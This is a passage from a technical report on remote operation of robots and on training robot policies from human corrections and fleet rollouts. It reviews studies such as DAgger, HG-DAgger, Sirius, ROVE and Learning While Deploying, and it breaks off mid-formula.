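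Delay hurts fast tasks most. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a humanoid under human control returned 80% of ping-pong balls at the lowest delay and 20% at the highest, while the time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators fitting a sample into a slot could still cope with a one-second round-trip delay, but at two seconds success fell from 90% to 65%.

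No single limit fits all these results because the tasks needed different speeds and precision, so a company could set a limit for each action. For instance, above 300 ms an operator might still steer a slow wheeled base away from a wall but would have to use remote guidance for anything involving glass.

One remedy is to make the robot move less than the operator's hand. At a scale of one half, a 4 cm overshoot by the hand becomes 2 cm at the gripper. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, found that the best scale at a given delay differs between people, so operators may need individual settings.

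### Understanding the scene after switching robots

An operator who switches from one robot to another has to learn the new robot's surroundings. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) uses a model by the psychologist Mica Endsley, which divides situation awareness into three levels, each dependent on the one before. In the vacuuming case, the operator has to see the hose and the chair, understand that the hose is wrapped around the leg, and predict that another pull will tip the chair.

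The closest measurements come from drivers who take over from a car's software. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times across studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally took over faster in urgent situations and tended to take longer when they were doing other tasks, especially demanding ones.

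A remote operator probably needs longer than 2.72 seconds, because a driver is already in the car and can feel it move, while the operator may never have seen the room before. Takeover time also measures how soon someone acts, which may be before they fully understand the scene. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, also argue that awareness differs significantly between remote and normal driving. Peng and colleagues did not measure how long switching takes, so a company would have to time its own operators.

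More camera views may not help an operator understand the scene. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people watching driving videos understood the scene less well when they also had a rear-view feed. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen.

Headsets are hard to wear for long, though. In the Maniformer team's tests, people reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes in a headset and 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. The headset average excludes two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes. Including them lowers it to about 16. An operator could use a screen between calls and put on the headset only for calls that need it, but the robot would have to wait longer while they put it on.

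### Remote guidance, shared control and teleoperation

Shared control falls between remote guidance and teleoperation, with the operator and the robot's software both contributing to the same movement. The three methods have different network requirements and make different mistakes more likely.

| | Remote guidance | Shared control | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator receives | A picture or a summary of the scene | Live video | Live video, often from several cameras |
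| Delay it can tolerate | Seconds, if the robot rechecks the scene before acting | Depends on which movements the software handles | About 0.1 s for precise work, longer for slow movements |
| Typical errors | A wrong choice from an incomplete or outdated picture | The operator and the software push in different directions | Overshooting, or pressing too hard |

Peng and colleagues reported that one uncompressed set of camera images took up about 25 MB, while a summary listing nearby objects and the planned path took up about 40 kB. Sending the images ten times a second would require about 2 gigabits per second, so live video needs heavy compression. Sending the summary at the same rate would require only about 3 megabits per second. Over public 5G, the summary arrived in 80 to 200 ms, compared with 800 to 1,000 ms for the images. But a summary can't include an object that the robot's software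 missed.

Delayed guidance works only if the robot checks that it still applies. For example, an operator may correctly tell a robot to go through a door, but a person may step into the doorway two seconds later.

Some shared control uses no learned policy. Maniformer compared an arm that followed position commands rigidly with one that yielded on contact. An experienced operator opened a door in 83% of 30 attempts with the rigid arm and in all 30 with the yielding one. In a representative run, the peak force fell from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. Yielding locally is particularly useful over a slow link, because the arm responds to contact before the operator can see it.

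### Assistron and a VLA that shares control

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets a VLA move an arm through open space and asks a person to help when the arm is about to grip or release something. VLAs often choose the right object but narrowly miss it, so a person's help is most useful at these moments.

The user speaks an instruction, and the VLA starts moving the arm. Assistron requests help when the VLA plans to open or close the gripper and a detector using the wrist camera finds that the gripper is close to an interaction. It then suspends the VLA's gripper command and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

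Averaging the two commands could cause the same problem as in the example of the chair with a route on either side. Suppose −1 means left, +1 means right, and the VLA rates both equally. If it outputs −1 while the user pushes the joystick to +0.6, the average is −0.2, which sends the arm almost straight at the chair.

Assistron instead treats the joystick command as evidence about what the user wants:

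*p*(*a* | *u*) ∝ *p*(*u* | *a*) × *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is how likely the VLA is to choose action *a*, and *p*(*u* | *a*) is how likely the user is to give command *u* when they want action *a*. If the standard deviation of each of the VLA's two options is 0.2 and the joystick command's is 0.5, an exact calculation gives a 98% probability of going right, at about +0.94. The arm follows a route the VLA knows, on the side the user chose.

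Assistron approximates this while the VLA is generating the action. The VLA starts with random numbers at *t* = 0 and turns them into an action by *t* = 1. At each step, Assistron adds a push towards the user's command. For a single joint it is

*g* = ((1 − *t*) / *t*) × (*u* − *â*) / (*r*² + *σ*²)

where *â* is the current estimate of the finished action, *σ*² is the uncertainty in the user's command, and *r*² = (1 − *t*)² / ((1 − *t*)² + *t*²). Halfway through, *r*² is 0.5. If *σ*² is 0.1, the push is about 1.7 times the gap between *u* and *â*. If *σ*² is 1, it is about 0.7 times the gap, so the VLA keeps more influence.

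Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table, which involved opening a drawer and putting four objects in their places. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% when they could only give the VLA spoken instructions. The task took an average of 325 seconds with Assistron and 306 with the joystick.

Participants reported much less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick alone, but trusted it less. With Assistron, they were speaking or using the joystick for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds, which is roughly 40% less active time than with the joystick alone. At that rate, one person could serve fewer than two such robots, even with perfect timing.

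The system can't correct a VLA that has misinterpreted the task, and a user who wants a movement the VLA would never produce may have to work against it. Song and colleagues suggest switching to pure teleoperation in such cases. The system is meant for people with motor impairments, but the study's participants were able-bodied. The study also did not test control over a delayed network.

### Sixteen search missions with and without operator control

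Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions in which robots searched for objects such as helmets, ropes and mannequins. Four were earlier hour-long cave runs in which operators teleoperated the robots for less than nine minutes in total.

The other 12 were half-hour missions on an outdoor course, in six matched pairs. In one mission of each pair, an operator could direct three or four robots. In the other, the robots explored alone, and the operator only reviewed the objects they detected. Safety staff followed the robots on foot and could stop them.

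Operators mostly gave high-level directions, such as which area to search first, and teleoperated for about two minutes per mission. They stepped in to save time, to guide robots through narrow gaps and rough ground, and to send them to places the software had missed. Some stepped in for reasons that had little to do with the robot, as when one operator felt more need to intervene because he was in a bad mood and another mentioned "panic" as time ran out.

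Teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects, compared with a reported 81 for the robots alone. The mission-by-mission results for the robots alone add up to 79, so the reported total seems to include two objects classified after time ran out. Most of the gap comes from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle left only a narrow passage. The robots alone got stuck and found 7 objects, while the team with an operator found 14. In the other five pairs, the scores were equal or differed by at most three.

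This supports calling an operator for specific obstacles more than having one direct the robot constantly. Safety staff recorded two stops with an operator and three without, too few to show a difference in safety. Both operators were experts with about 100 runs each, so a new operator might help less.

Directing robots also took attention away from other work. Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a newly detected object when they were directing robots and 68 seconds when they weren't. They rated the work as more demanding, and one said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else."

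### Operators' mistakes and loss of attention

Taking over can cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent. One operator in the search study recalled an earlier cave run in which he and his colleagues didn't trust the software, took control and made the robots roll over, damaging them. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less often. Training could include runs in which the robot works alone, so that new operators learn which awkward movements it can finish by itself.

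Operators can also lose focus when the robots are doing well. One operator submitted several finds late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things". The missions were too short to show how attention changes over a full shift, and how long someone can comfortably wear a headset doesn't measure that either.

A company can test operators' attention by mixing staged calls into the real ones, using recordings that contain a known danger. If an operator spots the danger in all 30 staged calls, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The company would need more staged calls, or results pooled across operators, to detect a small decline in attention late in a shift.

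### Checks before the robot resumes

Handing back control too early can undo the operator's work. In the remote-driving sequence, the car also has to tell the operator when self-driving is available again. For a robot in a building, the operator and the software could go through these checks:

1. The robot is stable, and anything it is holding is secure.
2. The original problem is gone, so the hose is clear of the chair and not just slack.
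3. The detector's readings are below the stricter thresholds for handing back control.
4. The robot shows its next movement on the screen, and the operator approves it.
5. The operator confirms the handover, and the robot acknowledges it.
6. The operator watches the first few seconds of movement before taking another call.

The fourth check can show that the policy is about to repeat its mistake, such as pulling the hose around the same chair leg. The fifth keeps the operator and the software from each waiting for the other to act.

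Assistron returns control to the VLA when the user finishes the grasp and stops moving the joystick. This is convenient for someone working beside the arm, but a remote operator may pause to think or because of delay. If the robot treated a lost connection as a still joystick, the VLA could start moving the arm again with nobody watching. A remote system should therefore keep the robot in its safe hold until the operator deliberately hands control back.

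## Train the policy on human demonstrations and corrections

When an operator frees a robot's trapped hose, the recording shows how a person handled a situation the robot could not. Engineers can add the recording to the training data so that robots may later free a trapped hose without help. They have to choose which parts to use, because the recording also shows the robot failing and perhaps the operator making mistakes.

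### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Training usually starts with behaviour cloning. People perform the task, often by teleoperation, while software records each state *s* and the action *a* they took. The policy then learns to predict the action from the state. In a common version, engineers train the policy to maximise the average of log *π*(*a* | *s*) over the recordings, where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to the person's action.

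The recordings contain only states that the demonstrators reached. Suppose everyone who demonstrates vacuuming keeps the hose behind them. If the robot turns slightly too far and the hose ends up in front of it, no recording shows what to do next. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which may take it even further from the recorded states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much these errors can cost:

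*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π**) + *T*²*ε*

*J* is a policy's expected total cost over a run of *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. *π* is the robot's policy, *π** is the policy of the expert it copies, and *ε* is the robot's error rate per step in states the expert visits.

For a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, the upper bound on extra failures is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or one at every step.

A simple model shows why the number of steps off course can grow roughly with the square of the task length. If a robot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately after each error, it would average only one. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, it averages about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task length almost quadruples the number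 of steps off course.

Errors don't always compound this badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the damage can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*² when engineers train on log-probabilities, as above. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and that the policy is flexible enough to copy the expert exactly. In their test of a simulated walking robot, the gap between the copy and the expert, adjusted for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

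Other work suggests that errors can compound even faster than the square of the task length. A robot arm's actions are continuous, meaning it can move 3.1 cm, 3.2 cm or any distance in between. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with task length, even if the robot's dynamics are stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. In action chunking, the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before planning again. Exploratory data collection gives the policy demonstrations from a wider range of states.

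### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, the method that gave the robot-gated algorithms their names, asks the expert what to do in the states that the robot itself reaches. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. In round *i*, the system performs the task again. At each step it uses the expert's action with probability *β_i* and the robot's action otherwise.
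3. The expert labels every state in the run with the action they would have taken, including the states where the robot acted.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. After the last round, they keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

The mixing in step 2 keeps an early, poor policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach. If *β* halves each round, the expert controls 100% of steps, then 50%, then 25%. Engineers can also let the robot control every step after the first round, which Ross and colleagues say often works best.

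Their limit for DAgger is

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π**) + *uTε_N* + a constant

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *ε_N* is the lowest average error rate any single policy could achieve over the states visited in training. If the expert can get back on course within five steps, *u* is about 5. With 100 steps and an *ε_N* of 1%, the extra cost is at most about 5 plus the constant, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. *ε_N* may well be higher than *ε*, because the robot's mistakes produce more varied states. If *ε_N* were 3%, the limit would be about 15 plus the constant.

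The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the robot's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of *T*. An expert can pick up a dropped sponge but can't undo a scald, so this result supports using DAgger to finish more chores but doesn't show that the trained robot is safe around people.

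Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering on a track with no barriers. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were so similar that none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore never learned what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and he often stayed stuck there. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and the later policies learned to get free. Mario travelled slightly farther when the expert kept some control after the first round (an average of 3,030 units per stage with *β* halving each round, compared with 2,980 with no expert control), possibly because he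 spent less time stuck in the same place during data collection.

### Why people should have full control while they correct

Labelling actions without controlling the robot is awkward. Someone labelling a driving run might turn the wheel left and see the car go straight on, because the car is following the policy's action. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to see the effect of their actions to act well. Mixing the person's actions with the policy's can feel like a delay in the steering, and the person may overcorrect. The training data then contain exaggerated movements that the person would not make in a car that responded normally. It is also dangerous to leave a half-trained policy in control of a real car so that someone can label its mistakes.

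In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the person sees it getting into trouble. The person then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. The software adds only these corrections to the training data. The robot-gated methods also give the operator full control during a correction.

In the driving experiment, the robot car had to weave between parked cars about 30 m apart on a two-lane, one-way road. All three methods started with 10,000 labels of ordinary driving. Each method then collected about 2,000 more labels in each of five further rounds, though HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because its policy rarely led the car into unsafe situations.

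In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than behaviour cloning or DAgger. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the policy controlled more of the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human driver's labels got worse because the car responded less and less to the driver's steering.

They then trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The table shows the results.

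| Method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The test covered only about a kilometre per method. A car that left the road three times per kilometre on average would still have about a 5% chance of staying on it for that distance, so the test can't show that HG-DAgger was better than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the real-car data are too limited for firm conclusions.

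The software also used the interventions to set a threshold for detecting trouble. Each time the person took over, it recorded how much the policies in an ensemble disagreed, and it set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of those values. In simulation, runs that started in states with disagreement above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it.

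HG-DAgger relies on the person to keep the car safe during training, so Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. A remote operator looking after several robots can't do this.

### What is wrong with correction data

Corrections over-represent the situations where a robot has trouble. If operators control a robot for 2% of its running time, training only on their corrections leaves out the other 98%. The policy may start trying to free hoses that aren't caught, or forget chores it had already learned. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training only on newly collected data often makes a policy worse in other settings.

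The recordings also include the robot's mistakes before the person takes over. If engineers label that part as normal robot behaviour, the policy learns to repeat those mistakes.

People also correct robots in different ways. Two operators may steer around a chair on opposite sides, and both may be right. A third may bump into it because they are new to the job. Zhai and colleagues say that training a skilled operator can take weeks or months. To put test tubes into a rack, for example, operators have to learn to lift the tube well clear of the hole and then slow down for the insertion.

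### Reweighting the recordings with Sirius

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present Sirius, the predecessor of the Sirius-Fleet system. It sorts recorded actions into four classes and changes how much each class counts in training. The weight of an action in class *c* is

*w* = *P**(*c*) / *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the class's share of the recordings and *P**(*c*) is the share engineers want it to have. Sirius sets corrections to 50% and the robot's actions just before a correction to zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. With made-up shares for the recordings, the weights would be:

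| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Robot's actions just before a correction | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 68% | 30% | 0.44 |

In the tests, a person watched a robot arm constantly and took over when it was doing badly. The policy went through three rounds of training and use on four tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Two of the tasks were in simulation and two were on a real arm. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm than with earlier methods. The person also had to intervene for a smaller share of the time with each round.

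The policy got worse when any class lost its special treatment. Giving corrections a 50% share worked best in both simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data.

They also tested which runs to delete when storage is full. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions first and keeping only 500 worked at least as well as keeping all the data (more than 3,000 runs for one task), and training converged twice as fast.

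Each task had only one operator, so the study can't show how well these weights work when operators differ in skill. The operator's measured reaction time was about 2 seconds, or 15 robot actions, and the study discarded that much data before each correction.

Discarding only the 2 seconds before the operator's first command would be wrong for a robot that calls a remote operator. In the earlier hose example, the robot tugged for 12 seconds before its timer went off, then let go and stood still for about 47 seconds until the operator took control. The discarded 2 seconds would contain only standing still, and all the tugging would remain in the data as normal robot behaviour. Engineers should instead count back from the call, far enough to cover the whole failed attempt. They should also delete the waiting time, or the policy may learn to stand still beside a caught hose.

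### Learning from people who use different strategies

*IIFL*, short for implicit interactive fleet learning, avoids averaging two operators' routes around a chair by using a policy that scores possible actions instead of producing one directly. The policy gives each action *a* in state *s* an energy *E*(*s*, *a*), and lower energy means a better match with what people did. The probability of choosing the action is

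*π*(*a* | *s*) = *e*^(−*E*(*s*, *a*)) / *Z*(*s*)

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If going left and going right both have an energy of 0 and going straight has an energy of 5, the robot chooses left or right 49.8% of the time each and drives at the chair 0.3% of the time.

The same approach can prevent needless calls. The software trains two of these policies on different samples of the data and measures how much their energies differ for the actions each would choose:

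*D* = average of (*E*₂ − *E*₁) over policy 1's actions + average of (*E*₁ − *E*₂) over policy 2's actions

If both policies rate left and right equally, *D* is zero and the robot doesn't call the operator. In an unfamiliar room, where the policies have learned nothing in common, *D* is likely to be large.

In the physical test, two people helped four robot arms push cubes around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always pushed clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table shows averages over three runs of 150 timesteps.

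| Policy | Help during the run | Successes | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Resets only | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary | Resets and steering | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| Energy-based | Resets only | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Energy-based (*IIFL*) | Resets and steering | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Changing the type of policy helped more than adding steering. The energy-based policy without steering had almost three times as many successes as the ordinary policy with steering. Adding steering to the energy-based policy produced 16 more successes, but some may have come directly from the operators' help during the run, so the figure doesn't measure how much the policy learned.

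The energy-based policy takes about half a second longer to choose each action, which could be too slow for an arm that has to react to contact. The method also assumes that everyone's strategy is close to the best possible, so it would copy a clumsy operator's way around the chair along with the good ones.

### Learning from imperfect corrections with ROVE

Corrections are especially clumsy on humanoids, because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands with little or no sense of touch. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, presents a training method to address this problem. When the robot seems about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. A second person, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and then takes control. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the robot's hand back.

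*ROVE* therefore divides each recording into three stages: the robot acting alone, the operator adapting, and the operator recovering the task. Engineers delete the pause before the takeover. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate how well the task is going in each state. Every step subtracts 1 point, and a run that the robot fails alone subtracts another 500. When an operator takes over, the 500-point penalty comes at the end of the adapting stage.

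Suppose an operator adapts for 20 steps and then needs 60 more to finish. The first recovery step scores about −60, while the first adapting step scores about −580. The critic therefore learns to score the adapting steps as part of the failure.

The critic is also trained to make optimistic estimates, which lean towards what a good recovery could achieve. Training gives outcomes better than the critic's estimate a weight of 0.7 and worse ones a weight of 0.3. If half the recordings from a certain state lead to a score of −100 and half to −200, the critic's estimate is −130, whereas an ordinary average would be −150.

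The software then rates each block of 16 actions by its advantage:

advantage = points during the block + estimate after it − estimate before it

A block that moves the estimate from −130 to −100 has an advantage of −16 − 100 + 130 = 14. If the operator hesitates and the estimate stays at −130, the advantage is −16. Software labels the top 30% of blocks as good and the rest as bad. The policy trains on all the labeled blocks, and engineers steer it towards good ones when it runs.

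Researchers tested this on a humanoid that wiped writing off a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. The whiteboard test had only 20 trials, so the true final success rate on that task could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

When the researchers instead trained the policy to copy every correction as if it were expert behaviour, as HG-DAgger does, it did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and often hesitated. A company that adds raw corrections to its training data could therefore make its humanoids perform worse.

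The evidence about where to put the penalty is weaker. Moving it from the end of the adapting stage to the moment of takeover, with other settings equal, cut success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, but that is a difference of only three successes in 20 trials.

The toaster task also shows why a fixed cut-off can fail. Operators mostly stepped in after the robot had failed three to five times to insert the bread. Discarding the last 2 seconds before each correction would leave the earlier failed attempts in the data.

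### Putting together a training batch

Engineers train a policy on small batches of recorded actions and choose how much of each batch comes from each source. Zhai and colleagues used roughly equal amounts of the original training data, corrections and the useful parts of the robot's own runs. The table shows this split for a batch of 96 actions, with made-up totals for the recordings.

| Source | Recorded actions | Actions per batch | Average uses of each action in 1,000 batches | What the policy learns |
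|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20,000 | 32 | 1.6 | How to do the whole chore from start to finish |
| Corrections | 2,000 | 32 | 16 | How to get out of trouble |
| Successful rollouts | 60,000 | 32 | 0.5 | How to do the chore directly, in conditions it meets at work |

Training uses each correction ten times as often as each demonstration. This makes good use of scarce data, but it also repeats any mistake in a correction 16 times, so engineers should check corrections most carefully.

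A policy can learn to recover from errors without learning to avoid them. Zhai and colleagues think corrections had this effect in their tests, where one round of training increased the success rate but made the robots slower. After a second round, with more and better rollouts, the robots worked more directly. On a task that involved putting a beaker in a refrigerator, they went from 10 completions an hour before this training to 19 after one round and 42 after two.

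A successful rollout can still include an unsafe movement, such as swinging an arm past a child's face, so engineers need to check each rollout for these before adding it to the batch. They need other methods to choose the useful parts of rollouts and to learn from failed ones.

### When a robot seldom calls

The calling threshold affects which corrections a company collects. If a robot calls only when its software detects trouble, operators rarely correct the mistakes that the software misses. The robot may then remain overconfident in those situations.

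Suppose a fleet has 100 failures a week. Fifty happen in unfamiliar rooms, where the detector catches 90% of them. The other fifty happen when a robot puts a glass too near the edge of a familiar shelf, and the detector catches only 10%. Operators therefore provide 45 corrections for unfamiliar rooms and 5 for glasses.

After training on these, the fleet might have 10 failures a week in unfamiliar rooms and 45 with glasses. Justified calls would fall from 50 to about 14, a drop of 73%, but failures would fall only from 100 to 55. A manager who looked only at calls would overestimate the improvement. The robots would also call an operator for only a quarter of their failures, down from half.

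To find failures the robot misses, someone else has to be able to start a correction. In Zhai and colleagues' system, a floor worker watches the robots and can order a takeover with a portable keyboard. Each order also becomes a training example for the software that predicts when a takeover is needed. The floor worker also sets up situations in which the policy often fails, so the operator can record more corrections for them.

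In homes, a company could instead have operators watch a random sample of runs. Watching one run in 50 would catch only about one of the 45 undetected glass failures each week. Residents would probably catch more if asked to report anything broken or badly done. Engineers could then recreate the shelf in a test kitchen and have an operator demonstrate where to put the glass.

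## Train on the fleet's own runs

Every correction takes operator time, so a company that trains only on corrections has to hire more operators as its fleet grows. The robots produce far more recordings of their own work, called rollouts. If 100 robots each work eight hours a day and operators control them for 2% of that time, the fleet records 16 hours of corrections and 784 hours of rollouts a day. Several research groups now use those rollouts to improve the policy.

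Corrections may also become less useful when a fleet has too many robots for its staff to supervise. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on corrections from fleets of different sizes. On a phone-packing task, success rose from 32.5% with four robots to 65.0% with eight, but only to 67.5% with 16. On a stool-assembly task, success fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. They suggest that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots, although the recordings also changed in other ways.

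### How robots learn from each other's runs

The systems in this section share a basic loop:

1. Engineers train a first policy on human demonstrations, and sometimes on corrections, and install it on every robot.
2. The robots work in parallel, and each one uploads its recording when a run ends.
3. A central computer adds the recordings to a shared pool and keeps training the policy on samples from it.
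4. The robots receive the updated policy and switch to it between runs, so that no recording mixes two policies.

A robot can then benefit from another's experience, for example when opening a stiff drawer for the first time. The systems differ mainly in which parts of the recordings they train on and how much people still contribute.

### Scoring recordings with a value model

π*0.6, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from demonstrations, rollouts and corrections together. Its training method, RECAP, has a value model that does the same job as the critic in *ROVE*. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the software uses the model's estimates to label actions as good or bad, and the policy trains on both kinds.

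A failed run can therefore still be useful. If a robot picks up a plug neatly and then drops it, the policy can learn the grasp without learning the drop.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) notes that RECAP treats every human correction as good. This could be a problem on humanoids, because copying clumsy corrections made the policy worse in the *ROVE* experiments.

### Updating the policy while the robots work

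RECAP normally works in batches, according to *SOP* (2026). Robots collect recordings, engineers train the policy offline, and the robots then try the new version. SOP (scalable online post-training) instead trains continuously, and new policies reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds.

In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots, all using one policy, restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes. People could take over when a robot was about to fail. For each task, the central computer drew between 20% and 80% of the training data from new recordings and the rest from older demonstrations. It used a larger share of new recordings when the policy was predicting them poorly.

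After three hours, the policy that learned from corrections with HG-DAgger succeeded at 94% of grocery tasks, 96% of laundry tasks and 98% of box tasks. RECAP did less well in the same system, especially on groceries, where the pool of more than 500 objects made it hard to train an accurate value model.

Training on recordings of the robot's current mistakes raised its success rate more than adding demonstrations did. In one comparison, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

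More robots also shortened training, though less than *SOP*'s description of "near-linear" scaling suggests. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success on groceries, two took 127 minutes and four took 72. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, but total robot time rose from 2.9 to 4.8 hours. The reported throughput excludes the time people spent resetting the scene between runs.

### Learning from success and failure

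Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a reward instead of only copying recorded actions. Their system, Learning While Deploying, gives a reward of 1 when a run succeeds and 0 otherwise. They tested it on 16 two-armed robots with one policy for eight tasks. Four tasks involved groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each of these took three to five minutes.

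A network called the critic scores a planned block of 30 actions by how likely it is to lead to success. The critic learns to match this target:

target = *r* + *γ*³⁰ × *V_τ*(*s′*)

Here *r* is the reward during the block, *s′* is the situation after it, and *γ* is 0.9999, so a later success counts slightly less. *V_τ*(*s′*) is an optimistic estimate of what the robot can achieve from *s′*.

To make that estimate, a second network predicts the whole range of critic scores for actions recorded in similar situations. Suppose four recorded ways of pouring tea score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is only 0.375, even though one of them usually works. The 80th percentile is 0.9, so the target for the block before the pour would be about 0.897. The software uses a lower percentile when the predicted scores are more spread out, because a high score is then less trustworthy.

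The policy then shifts its actions to raise the critic's score, while staying fairly close to the policy trained on demonstrations. Replacing the range of scores with a single estimate lowered the average on the long tasks from 91% to 78%.

After four hours of online training, or about 60 robot-hours, the average over all eight tasks was 95%. The policy trained only on demonstrations averaged 76%, and RECAP and HG-DAgger each averaged 85%.

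The 95% combines complete successes on the grocery tasks with partial credit on the long tasks, where each step earns credit and a step that needed a retry earns half. A robot that did seven of eight tea-making steps perfectly and failed the other would score 87.5% without completing the task.

People also did much of the work before online training began. The policy started with 337 hours of human demonstrations and 188 hours of recordings in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Together, these were almost nine times the robot-hours of online training, during which people still intervened when necessary.

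### Cutting the mistakes out of a run

A single run can contain good work, a mistake and a recovery. Training on all of it teaches the mistake, but throwing the run away loses the recovery. HELP, which uses two people for twelve robots, has a model that cuts each rollout into segments. For a robot that frees its own vacuum hose, the segments might be:

- vacuuming normally, which the software keeps as progress;
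- tugging at the caught hose, which it removes as a cause of failure;
- standing still, which it removes as idle time;
- backing up until the hose comes loose, which it keeps as a recovery.

Zhai and colleagues report final success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. With the same amount of correction data, training on both the corrections and the useful segments raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone. If corrections alone raised it by 10 percentage points, training on both would raise it by 15 to 30.

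HELP still depends on its teleoperator's corrections, and its floor worker both orders takeovers and resets the scenes. Zhai and colleagues consider such help necessary because VLAs often can't find the right action on their own in unfamiliar situations.

### Collective Experience Learning, step by step

Yu and colleagues go further with Collective Experience Learning, which uses no new demonstrations or corrections after initial training. Failed runs determine which successful actions the policy practises most. The method works as follows:

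1. The robots work alone, and a person labels each finished run as a success or a failure.
2. The software adds successful runs to a shared pool. It describes each moment by a list of numbers that combines features of the camera images with the positions of the robot's joints.
3. When a run fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
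4. It searches the successful runs for the stretches most like this clip and keeps the best one from each of the ten closest runs.
5. It extends each stretch by up to a second at both ends and makes training use those actions more often.
6. The policy trains only on actions from successful runs, and the robots receive the updated version.

The search has to allow for robots working at different speeds. For each frame of the failed clip, the matching stretch moves forward by one or two frames, so it can last up to twice as long as the clip. The software chooses the stretch with the lowest average difference:

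difference = (1/*M*) × Σ ‖*z_i* − *z′_i*‖

where *M* is the number of frames in the clip, *z_i* describes frame *i*, and *z′_i* describes its match in the successful run. In one failed run, a robot kept adjusting the lid of the phone box until it toppled. The search found successful runs in which another attempt at the same stage had worked.

Each block of 30 successful actions has a priority, which changes after each failure that produces a match:

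new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

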